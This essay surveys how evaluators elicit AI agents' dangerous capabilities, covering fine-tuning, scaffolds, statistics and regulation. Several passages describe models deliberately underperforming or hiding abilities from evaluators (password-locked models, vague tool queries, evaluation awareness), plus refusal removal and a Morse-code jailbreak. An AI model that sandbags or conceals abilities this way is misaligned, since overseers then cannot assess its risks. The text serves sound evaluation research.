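Fine-tuning also works only under certain conditions. A model that would underperform on the test must underperform on the training tasks too, or the training has nothing to correct. The training examples must be at least as good as what the model could do by itself. Clymer points out that on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. Training such an agent to work like a person might make it worse.

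### Open and closed models

The right kind of elicitation also depends on what an attacker can change:

| Source of the threat | What can change | Elicitation that fits |
|---|---|---|
| A user of a closed model | Prompts, tools, scaffold, number of attempts | Prompting a helpful-only model in strong scaffolds |
| A user of a closed model with a fine-tuning service | The same, plus whatever training the service allows | Prompting, plus training through that service |
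| Anyone who downloads an open model | The same, plus the weights themselves | Fine-tuning with a serious attacker's budget |
| The model's own behaviour in deployment | The situations it meets | Fine-tuning on the task, unless there is good evidence against sandbagging |

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss. They wanted to estimate what an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing could achieve. They used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals and then trained it on biology or hacking tasks with tools.

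On written questions about creating biological threats, the model scored 0% before this training because it refused to answer. Afterwards it exceeded the estimated expert score of 20%. OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about what people could do with the downloaded model from a prompting-only test of the original version. But most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing, so prompting a helpful-only version with a browser would have given a much better estimate.

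Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 CTFs, but its improvement on harder, professional-level ones was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training could not help by removing refusals. The trained model could browse the web, but it didn't try to in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach. For this model, a hacking test that relied on prompting alone would have been roughly accurate.

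That result may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily as an agent, which probably left less capability for further training to bring out. Wallace and colleagues also used simple scaffolds and acknowledge that more elaborate ones might have raised the scores. Fine-tuning doesn't reveal what a model could do with a tool that the testers never provided, so a worst-case test needs both fine-tuning and the relevant tools.

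A mistake about an open model is harder to correct, because the developer can't recall the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that developers should set more cautious capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. It notes that fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, which limits how many people could do it. But one capable attacker can share the modified model with everyone else.

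For a closed model, tests that rely on prompting alone may match the threat well. An attacker who can only send text can't fine-tune away a hidden weakness, though they may get past refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 to approximate a successful jailbreak. If skilled testers can't get dangerous results from such a model with good scaffolds and a large budget, an outsider probably can't either. This argument no longer applies if the developer offers fine-tuning to customers or someone steals the weights, and it doesn't cover what the model might do by itself.

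### Fine-tuning can teach a new skill

A score after fine-tuning can also be too high, because training may teach the model something it couldn't do before. In Taylor and colleagues' contest, one task was noughts and crosses against an opponent that always responded the same way. A single example showed the model a sequence of moves that always won, and most models then scored close to 100%. Because they had learned the winning moves from the example, their scores were weak evidence of any hidden skill at the game.

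The same problem makes smaller gains hard to interpret. Some honest models improved by about 10 points on other tasks after training on one example. Oak improved by about 35 points on the hacking tasks, although giving it its password raised its score by only 13 points. The training had removed the sandbagging and apparently also improved something else, such as how Oak worked with the tools.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model learns in training. They note that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical in the model's behaviour. A hidden ability should, however, need less information from the training examples to bring it out. Their measure is

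excess description length = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Here ℓᵢ is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to example i using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. The more probability the model assigns to the correct answer, the fewer bits are needed. L is the average number of bits needed to encode the correct answer to a new example after training.

Suppose each answer takes four bits to encode at first and one bit by the end of 1,000 examples. If the drop comes after ten examples, the total is 10 × 4 + 990 × 1 = 1,030 bits, which is 30 more than if every answer had taken one bit. If the drop comes after 500 examples, the excess is 1,500 bits. The first pattern looks more like bringing out an existing ability, and the second more like teaching a new one. The measure doesn't give a clear cutoff between the two, and a model may also learn quickly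 just because the examples show it the right answer format.

How much the difference matters depends on the threat. Someone who downloads an open model can teach it new skills, so the score after fine-tuning is relevant even if the original model lacked them. An attacker who can only send prompts to a closed model can't do this, so a threshold based on the fine-tuned score might lead to unnecessary safeguards.

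Many evaluators can't fine-tune the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which lets them send prompts and read responses. This can include access to a helpful-only model, but fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data requires deeper access. Developers worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets and that a leaked training set could help attackers. They also need staff to supervise the access.

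Time also limits what outside evaluators can test. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that even three weeks is usually too short to design new tests or build special scaffolds. Fine-tuning adds more work, because evaluators must collect good examples and check what the training has changed. Prompting a helpful-only model may be the best test an outsider can run, but its result isn't necessarily an upper limit on what the model can do.

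### When added reasoning lowers a score

These problems also affect scaffold ablations. Suppose an agent solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, but only 6 when the scaffold makes it write out its reasoning first. The model may reason badly and abandon good ideas. It may recognise that the task is harmful and put in little effort. Or it may recognise that it is being tested and fail on purpose. A new prompt could raise the score in any of these cases, so an improvement wouldn't show which explanation was right.

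Reading a model's reasoning can help testers detect deliberate underperformance. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that text in a model's context could lead it to underperform on purpose, and that its written reasoning almost always revealed the decision. But a model can underperform without writing down a plan. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak directly to do badly, and the testers found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts.

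Deliberate underperformance can also look like clumsiness with a tool. When one of Jang and colleagues' models was underperforming on biology questions, it used its search tool to look up vague phrases such as "biology studies" instead of the name of the virus in the question. An evaluator who had just added the search tool might conclude that the model couldn't use it well. Another AI model reviewed the transcripts and could reliably tell this model from smaller ones that were genuinely less able, so reading transcripts closely may still catch simple cases.

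Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from scores on agent tasks than on multiple-choice tests. A model that guesses on 100 questions with four options will get about 25 right, and has about a 4% chance of getting 17 or fewer. A much lower score would suggest that it knows the answers and is avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so this check can miss them. The check doesn't work at all for CTFs, because guessing a flag almost never succeeds, so a score can't fall noticeably below chance.

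A component can change the score just by altering the text around the task. Oak underperformed on hacking tasks when the scaffold listed its tools with the usual four-space indentation, and did better with two spaces. The researchers had built in this trigger, and a natural one might be quite different. Still, an evaluator who replaced a tool and reformatted the list at the same time could credit the new tool with an improvement that came from the formatting.

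The run without the component can also be misleading, because agents may build the component themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents in a July 2026 evaluation set up their own shared message board.

If the evaluator can fine-tune the model, the most useful comparison is to train it on the same correct solutions in both scaffolds and test it on new tasks. Suppose the scores of 12 and 6 both rise to 16. The reasoning step no longer lowers the score, so the original drop wasn't a fixed limit. The evaluator would have a better estimate of what an attacker with access to the weights could achieve, but still wouldn't know what caused the drop, because the training could have corrected poor reasoning, reluctance or sandbagging, and may also have taught the model something new.

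## What does a lower score allow an evaluator to conclude?

An agent that breaks into a test machine shows that the model can do it, but a failure shows only that this scaffold, with this budget and number of attempts, didn't get the model to do it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that evaluations can therefore set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound.

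In Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model reached 71% in a single attempt with the new scaffold, so most of the gain came from the scaffold rather than from retries. The 5% may have been an accurate score for the first agent, but it was a very poor estimate of what the model could do.

Evaluators need to check successes too. Milner and colleagues found neither an attack nor verifiable reasoning behind 16% of the flags their agents recovered. Barnett and Thiergart point out that success in a controlled test doesn't show how well the ability carries over to real targets. But once a transcript shows that the agent got the flag by solving the task, a later failure in another scaffold doesn't invalidate that result.

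A negative ablation is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a model is. In the earlier notation, a safety decision depends on the maximum of S over scaffolds, and testing a worse scaffold cannot lower that maximum. GPT-4o solved seven Cybench tasks in the structured shell and six with web search, so its best score is still seven.

### Four conclusions from one lower score

The most modest conclusion is **"This component does not help this model here,"** where "here" covers the tasks, the budget and the rest of the scaffold. It requires only that the drop was not caused by chance or faulty measurement. Cybench doesn't support even this conclusion about web search, because the difference was one task out of 40.

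The conclusion **"This component does not help attackers"** also requires that attackers would use a similar model on similar tasks, and would use the component no better than the tester did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved one more task with the same search tool than without it. Attackers can also try an agent both with and without a component. Suppose an agent solves tasks 1 to 7 without it, and tasks 1 to 4, 8 and 9 with it. The component lowers the score from seven to six, but an attacker who tries both versions on every task solves nine. Some of that gain may come from trying twice, so the fair comparison is with two attempts by the agent without the component.

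To conclude that **the model is near its ceiling**, an evaluator needs evidence that the best scaffold tested is close to the best anyone could build, and that extra budget or training would add little. An ablation tests neither, because it shows the effect of one change to an existing scaffold, and a much better scaffold might differ in many ways at once. Barnett and Thiergart add that models can learn from text they read during a task, without changes to their weights. A model that narrowly fails at each part of an attack might therefore pick up the missing skills as it works.

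**"The model is below the threshold"** requires the most. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions behind it:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- Any model that could carry out the real attack would also succeed at the test tasks. Otherwise, a model could fail the test and still cause harm by another route.
- The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

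*Safety Cases* (2024), which describes how developers could argue that a system is safe, adds the premise that the model must remain incapable for as long as people use it. A developer could argue that later scaffolds will bring only small gains, or could monitor progress and test again.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for hacking. Its example claims that the model can't raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". The argument goes from that claim to particular kinds of attack, then to CTFs that stand in for those attacks, and finally to the model's scores. The scores mean little without a human baseline, so the evaluators also need to estimate how non-experts and apprentices would do on the same CTFs with only internet search. The paper acknowledges as a weakness that a developer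 that wants to release a model has a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly on.

Their template treats each claim as either true or false, though they suggest that later versions could use probabilities. If an argument depends on four independent premises and each has a 90% chance of being true, there is a 66% chance that all four are true. If one is false, the model could still be below the threshold, but the test would no longer show that it is.

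The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer skip independent external evaluation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks it has already found acceptable. One condition is that the new model scores no more than negligibly higher than the older one on a set of lightweight benchmarks. A more capable model could meet this condition if the scaffold suited the older model better. The Code partly guards against this by also requiring that the developer foresees no materially different risks, knows of no relevant differences between the models, and allows a wide safety margin for measurement error. The case for skipping external evaluation has to rest largely on these other conditions, because the scores alone can't show that the new model is safer.

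### How much should repeated failures count?

The strength of the evidence that a model lacks an ability depends on how likely the tests were to reveal that ability. Barnett and Thiergart's claim that evaluations do not provide "strong evidence about the lack of capabilities" is therefore too general.

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 30% belief that a model can carry out a certain attack. If it can, any one scaffold has a 50% chance of showing it. After n independent failures, Bayes' rule gives

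P(ability | n failures) = 0.3 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.7).

The 0.7 is the initial probability that the model lacks the ability, in which case every scaffold fails. After five independent failures, the probability that the model has the ability is only 1.3%.

The failures are independent only if the reason one scaffold missed the ability doesn't make the others more likely to miss it. If all five have the same token budget and it is too small for the attack, they will all fail. If the five always succeed or fail together, five failures provide no more evidence than one.

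| Failed tests | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| None yet | 30% |
| One scaffold | 17.6% |
| Two independent scaffolds | 9.7% |
| Five independent scaffolds | 1.3% |
| Five scaffolds that always succeed or fail together | 17.6% |
| Five scaffolds with a 20% chance of a shared flaw | 8.1% |
| Five independent but weak scaffolds | 20.2% |

In the row with a 20% chance of a shared flaw, the flaw would prevent every scaffold from showing the ability, but each scaffold's overall chance of showing it is still 50%. Even an unlimited number of further failures couldn't bring the probability that the model has the ability below 7.9%. In the last row, each scaffold has only a 10% chance of showing the ability, so five failures are weaker evidence against it than one failure of a better scaffold.

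**The variety of scaffolds tested therefore matters more than the number.** Two scaffolds with unrelated weaknesses are more reassuring than 50 that always fail together. Useful differences are those that could change why a test fails. Three coding products with different instructions but the same token limit may all fail to complete the same long attack. An evaluator would learn more by raising the limit for one, fine-tuning the model in another, and asking a separate team to build the third.

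The same logic explains why Hardy and colleagues found that extra tasks couldn't make up for too few scaffolds. As the number of tasks on a benchmark grows without limit, the reliability of its model ranking approaches

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model × scaffold) / number of scaffolds].

The first variance measures lasting differences between models, and the second measures how much particular models suit particular scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of tasks across nine benchmarks instead of one would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. These figures are for rankings, and absolute scores, which matter more for a capability threshold, were less reliable on every benchmark.

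The weakest part of the Bayesian calculation is the 50%. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's full ability, and so cannot know how often a scaffold would miss it. Password-locked models can give a rough estimate of that rate, but a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that no prompt happens to bring out.

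### When is a low score reassuring?

A low score would be much better evidence if several well-tuned scaffolds, built by different teams, levelled off at about the same point. It would be stronger still if ten times the budget barely raised the score, and if the transcripts showed that the failures came from a missing skill. For example, an agent might find the vulnerable code with plenty of budget left and a working terminal, but repeatedly misunderstand how to exploit it.

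If several scaffolds produce similarly low scores, a single bad design is unlikely to be the cause. If a larger budget doesn't raise the score, that suggests the runs didn't stop too early. Transcripts help the evaluator distinguish a lack of skill from a broken interface, and the evaluator can check the missing skill by giving the agent a hint. An agent that completes the attack after being told one fact may need only a small improvement to do it alone. The low score is stronger evidence of inability if the agent still fails when given most of the solution.

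Goemans and colleagues suggest that in the most demanding tests, evaluators should keep revising the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until they see no more spurious failures and extra effort brings diminishing returns. Evaluators can stop earlier when testing what less sophisticated attackers could do. OpenAI's hacking tests of gpt-oss met part of this standard, since fine-tuning made little difference and most failures came from general weaknesses, but the scaffolds were simple.

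Even the full set of evidence has limits, because scaffolds from different teams may all lack an unpublished technique. Goemans and colleagues note that some people have reasons to keep better methods secret, and that a government may have a private collection of vulnerabilities that would make better training examples. They recommend setting the threshold low enough that a moderate improvement in the real world wouldn't make the model dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It describes a system that gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

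The limits are more serious for harm that a model might cause by itself, because evaluators then have to bring out nearly all of the model's capability, not just more than attackers could. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify assuming that evaluators have done this.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) formalises the problem for models that hide what they can do. It describes the model and the evaluator by which inputs each can tell apart. If a model can't distinguish two inputs, it must respond to both in the same way, and an evaluator who can distinguish them can expose the weakness. But if a model can make finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can ignore them and pass as a less able model. Behaviour can therefore prove that a model is able to make a distinction, but it can prove inability only if the model cooperates.

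The theory also supports using varied tests, since an additional monitor improves an evaluation only if it separates inputs that no existing monitor separates. However, the proof assumes that the model can work out the right disguise, and real models may not be able to. The result is also less of an obstacle if fine-tuning removes the concealment.

Evaluation researchers disagree about how much the evidence can improve. Some hope to make probabilistic forecasts. A team that had spent $1 million on elicitation could measure how the score rose with spending, then predict what 10 or 100 times as much would achieve. If the upper end of the forecast crossed the threshold, the developer would add safeguards. Sceptics reply that such a forecast depends on expert guesses about future techniques, and that a guarantee against all of them would require a much deeper understanding of AI. The forecasts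 still seem worth attempting, because even finding that scores don't follow a predictable trend would give developers a reason to leave a larger safety margin.

*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts. This would be useful even if every developer believed its model was safe, because critics could challenge a particular claim about the token budget or the choice of tasks. The paper also proposes stopping development of high-risk systems if the justifications are inadequate, which is a much larger step. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions about autonomous systems, so a strict version of the rule could halt work on advanced models now. No evaluation can settle whether that is right, because it depends on how much risk people should accept.

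### Choosing the best scaffold can overstate ability

An evaluator who responds by trying many scaffolds and reporting the highest score can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the agent's success rate. Suppose ten scaffolds each have a 30% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, independently. Some will score above 30% by luck, and the highest of the ten scores will average about 41%. If the evaluator then runs the top-scoring scaffold on 40 new tasks, its expected score is 30%.

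*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* describes this effect for programs that repeatedly try changes and keep the best one. Setting aside any error that affects all the candidates equally, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average overstatement as

(1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here h² is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences, σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and κ depends on the number of candidates. For ten candidates κ is about 1.54. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and half of their variance comes from real differences, the winner's score will be about 8 points too high.

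The same selection can make a harmful component look useful. Suppose a component lowers the score by 3 points, and the measured difference varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The component will appear to help about 16% of the time. An evaluator who keeps it only in those cases will record an average gain of about 1.6 points.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect by tuning prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions. Scoring the best prompt on the questions used to choose it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference values. For law questions with a random search over prompts, this method gave the right answer about whether tuning beat the default prompt in only 15 of 44 comparisons. Their own method was right in 42, but it had an advantage because the reference values followed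 the same selection rule.

The basic remedy is to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and report its score on a second, held-out set. The held-out tasks don't influence the choice, so luck on the first set can't inflate the reported score. Splitting a small benchmark leaves fewer tasks in each set, which makes both results noisier. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the split and averaging the held-out results.

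Selecting the best-scoring scaffold inflates the estimated success rate, but it doesn't invalidate individual successes. If the model broke into a difficult target by a real attack using the luckiest of ten scaffolds, it can do that at least sometimes. The evaluator should report the success as evidence of the ability and use held-out tasks to estimate how often it would happen again.

Tests can also overstate danger because they leave out parts of the real task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that chemical and biological evaluations usually test individual tools, while a real attempt to make a weapon might combine several AI systems. It concludes that it is unclear whether these tests underestimate or overestimate the risk.

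### The maximum, or what an attacker would achieve?

A policy could require safeguards based on the best performance anyone might get from a model, or on what a particular kind of attacker would probably achieve. The first standard is safer, but testing for it has no natural end, since evaluators can always try another scaffold. The second fits misuse better but requires a good estimate of what attackers can do.

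The UK's AI Security Institute tests models at the upper limit of their abilities and also uses elicitation experiments to model attackers with different technical skills, subject knowledge and computing power. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also combines these approaches by requiring state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that developers don't always connect their tests to attackers in this way. A concrete description of the attacker would make the claim easier to check. The Code's security rules describe one class of outside attackers as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. An evaluator could use a similar description to set the staff, time and budget for a test.

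The average attacker's performance is a reasonable guide to harms that add up over many small successes, such as fraud, but a poor one when a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 people want to attempt a catastrophic attack, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of building a good enough scaffold. Almost all of them will fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will build one. That person could then share it with the others.

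Barnett and Thiergart point out that the most capable attackers may have little reason to invest in a model that does no more than their own staff could. They have more reason to invest if the model exceeds human ability or can automate attacks on a large scale. The estimate of what attackers will achieve therefore also depends on the model's ability.

The most defensible approach is to look for the model's maximum performance first, then ask how much of it the relevant attackers could reproduce. Evaluators can repeat a successful attack with less money, simpler tools or less expert help, but a failure with a weak scaffold doesn't show what the model would have done with a strong one. If the concern is the model's own behaviour rather than misuse, the skill of human attackers is no reason to discount the maximum.

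## How should scaffold comparisons be run and reported?

A team looking for a model's best performance will try many scaffolds, and most of them will score below the winner. The lower scores are still useful if the team plans the comparisons properly and reports all of them. It could work through these steps:

1. Describe the attack that the test stands in for, and the attacker's skill, time, money and access to the model.
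2. Write down the expected result of each comparison, and the result that would change the safety decision.
3. Divide the tasks into a tuning set and a held-out set.
4. Tune each scaffold for each model on the tuning set, with similar effort.
5. Run the scaffold with and without each component on the held-out set, several times per task. If two components may interact, run all four combinations.
6. Record the tokens used and plot the score against them.
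7. Read transcripts, especially for tasks whose outcome changed.
8. Report the best held-out score and its interval, alongside the results of every other version.

### Planning the comparison

The description of the attacker determines many later choices. Suppose the threat is three people with some hacking experience, one month and $20,000 to spend on a closed model. They might find a jailbreak, so evaluators should test a helpful-only version. They can't fine-tune the model unless the developer sells that service. At $10 per attempt, about what AISI's long hacking runs cost on average, they can afford 2,000 attempts, so a test with three attempts per task could badly understate their chances of success.

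Written predictions make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Starace published predictions for GAIA in advance, so readers can see that one held on the easier questions and failed on the harder ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, describes a stricter practice in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Evaluators write, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model. A draft table with an empty row for every scaffold would make it harder to leave out those that performed worse.

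The team must also decide what to keep identical across scaffolds. *EvoX* (2026) describes a method that sorts test conditions into locked, shared and native. Native conditions are a scaffold's own settings and behaviour, which the comparison should preserve. In a hacking test, the model version, tasks, scoring and token budget could be the same for every scaffold, while each scaffold keeps its own way of shortening old history. The method checks the settings before a run, then inspects the requests that reach the model provider. A check like this might have caught the 2,000 responses in Gringras's data that came from the wrong Gemini model.

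### Tuning each scaffold fairly

Identical prompts can make a comparison less fair, because a prompt that suits one model badly reveals little about that model's ability. The International Network advises evaluators always to score outputs the same way, but to let prompts and settings differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do.

Unequal effort is harder to avoid. In METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, METR's usual scaffold gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. A simple scaffold that summarised older history seemed to do worse, but METR had spent much less time improving it. A team can reduce this problem by giving each scaffold the same number of tuning runs and hours of work. After the comparison, the team can spend its remaining time on the most promising scaffold.

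The tuning has to use separate tasks from the final test, because a scaffold chosen for its score on the test tasks will look better than it is. The International Network suggests using two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It wrote this advice for simpler tests than agent evaluations, and the proportions don't suit a small hacking benchmark. Cybench has 40 tasks, so this split would leave only 8 to 12 for the final comparison, enough to detect only a very large difference.

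The International Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Detecting a drop from 17.5% to 10% can take about 180 paired tasks. If only a quarter of the benchmark were held out for that comparison, the full benchmark would need about 720 tasks. A team with fewer tasks could hold out more tasks than it tunes on, or repeat the split several times and average the results.

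### Choosing the versions and budgets

The versions compared should include a simple baseline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, an August 2026 guide by Stephanie Jarmak, recommends testing a direct call to the model and a version that retries once after a failure. The retry must depend on a signal that a real user would have. If it is triggered by the test's own software marking an answer wrong, the agent gets help it would not have in real use. Without a retry baseline, a team may credit a planning step with a gain that came from making more attempts.

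Testing each model in two quite different scaffolds is a practical minimum. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested eight models this way, running each in Terminus-2, which works with models from different companies, and in one native scaffold. For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers recorded the software version where there was one, the model identifier and the range of run dates. Two scaffolds can show that a result depends on the scaffold, but they are too few to show how a model would do in scaffolds generally.

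The team should then report scores at several token budgets. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and used the same runs to calculate scores for smaller budgets, counting any run still unfinished at a given budget as a failure. The model's score rose only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. This method can underestimate performance at small budgets because METR's agents received a reminder to submit when they neared the 32-million-token limit. An agent that knew it had only 5 million tokens might have submitted sooner.

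The token count should include tokens used by planners and reviewers, and in failed calls and abandoned attempts. Jarmak recommends reporting tokens even when a team also reports dollar costs, because prices change. A team can usually set aside a version that costs more than another and scores no higher, but it should still report its result.

### A memory test with three versions

A test of memory needs more than a version with it and a version without it. Jarmak recommends comparing:

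- no memory
- raw transcripts of past attempts
- distilled notes, in which a model has written down lessons from those attempts

If raw transcripts and distilled notes both beat no memory, past experience helps. If the notes also beat the transcripts, distilling the experience helps further. A team that doesn't test raw transcripts could credit its note-writing method with a gain that any record of the earlier work would have produced.

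The main comparison should include only tasks for which the store holds something relevant. Consider an invented test with 200 held-out hacking tasks, where the agent has earlier experience of a similar target for 80 of them:

| Version | 80 tasks with a relevant memory | 120 other tasks | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28 (35%) | 22 (18%) | 50 (25%) |
| Raw transcripts | 36 (45%) | 18 (15%) | 54 (27%) |
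| Distilled notes | 36 (45%) | 22 (18%) | 58 (29%) |

On the 80 tasks, memory added ten percentage points, and the distilled notes did no better than the raw transcripts. On the other tasks, the agent with raw transcripts solved four fewer, perhaps because irrelevant text distracted it or perhaps by chance.

Comparing the agents on different sets of tasks could double the apparent benefit of the notes. If the team scored the agent with notes on the 80 relevant tasks and the agent without memory on all 200, the scores would be 45% and 25%. Half of that 20-point gap exists only because the 80 tasks are easier. The result for all 200 tasks still belongs in the report, because it shows how much memory helps when the store covers only some of the targets. An attacker who prepares for particular targets may have much better coverage.

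The team should also report how many tasks each version gained and lost. A rise from 28 to 36 solved tasks could mean 10 gains and 2 losses, with an exact p-value of 0.04, or 20 gains and 12 losses, with a p-value of 0.22. Jarmak cites a study of nearly 6,000 office-automation runs in which the best written skills outperformed the others mainly by causing fewer new failures, which the net scores did not show.

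Evaluators can also check whether the agent used its memory at all. In Jarmak's own benchmark, one apparently suitable task ran for 41 turns without a single call to the tool under test. Jarmak removed it from the comparison because both versions had in effect received the same treatment. Evaluators must set the rule for removing such tasks before anyone sees the outcomes, and it is safest to apply it in a pilot run. Two studies by Jarmak's team reached opposite conclusions about whether a retrieval tool helped. The studies differed in how they chose tasks and enforced use of the tool.

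The model that writes the notes must never see the answers. In a capture-the-flag test, a note containing the flag would let the agent copy the answer instead of finding it. The team should search the stored notes for flags before the final run and keep the held-out tasks out of the material the note-writing model reads.

Ke and colleagues tested the same three conditions on office tasks, where distilled lessons did best. But on their more varied computer tasks, raw attempts lowered the score. A team that had tested only one kind of memory on one benchmark could have concluded either that memory helps or that it hurts.

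### What governments ask for

The UK AI Security Institute asks its researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study and prevent data leakage, in which information from the test reaches the tuning process. Its elicitation checklist also covers fixing "egregious failures" and trying every prompt technique that could improve performance. Researchers share "both positive and negative results" internally, so colleagues don't repeat failed ideas. The institute's summary of the checklist doesn't specify how many scaffolds to try or when to stop improving them.

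The International Network's guide usefully advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final version. But it explicitly leaves out agent evaluations and scaffold design, and refers readers to other documents on those topics, including a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft covering both language models and agent systems. The announcement describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results, but sets no minimum for scaffold testing. In August, NIST opened a second draft for comment. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes this second draft and starts from the observation that evaluation methods vary between applications.

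The EU has the most specific requirements. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires state-of-the-art elicitation, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineering support to find bugs and refusals that could cause "artificially lowered capability estimates". A developer that signed the Code and got a negative ablation result would therefore need people who could check whether a fault had caused it.

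The version of the Code on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI law, also requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office "how the model was elicited" and to provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a broken tool spoils 20% of runs, there is a 33% chance that none of the five samples will show the problem. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs them.

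The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, but doesn't set its size. Developers must update their reports if, for example, new tools or more computing power at run time materially change what a model can do. The Code's glossary includes rerunning evaluations while varying individual parts, which is close to an ablation, but only as an example of good practice. The Code doesn't require a fixed number of scaffolds, results for each component, or publication of the versions that did worse.

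Developers can comply with the law in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models from August 2026.

### What developers disclose

In their safety policies, developers generally promise to look for a model's full capabilities. They give more detail in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies disclosed about elicitation for models released in 2025.

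| Model | Scaffolds and tools | Attempts and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | Resets and automatic summaries in CyberGym, a code editor and terminal, tools and scaffolds for biology and related tests | Flexible token limits in hacking tests, five attempts in a virology test |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Tools in hacking tests, scaffolds "where relevant" | 12 attempts in hacking tests |
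| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Reasoning and reflection loops, tools in hacking tests | 10 to 50 attempts in hacking tests |

OpenAI's card didn't specify which evaluations used custom scaffolds, prompts or further training. The comparison found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Even the more detailed entries list methods without their effects. Google DeepMind used reflection loops, but the comparison gives no score for runs without them, so readers can't tell whether they helped. These models are more than a year old, and newer cards may disclose more. Readers of any card should look for the rejected scaffolds' scores as well as the chosen scaffold's name.

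METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a better example of how to disclose a negative result. METR tested the model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and estimated a time horizon below one hour, far shorter than in METR's own scaffold. This is surprising for a model named after Codex, but METR suspects that the scaffold suits slightly different workflows from those METR's tasks need.

METR also disclosed that the two scaffolds hadn't run on exactly the same tasks, and that another scaffold might still give a higher score. It based its risk assessment on the better result. The report would be more useful with an interval for the Codex estimate and a task-by-task comparison.

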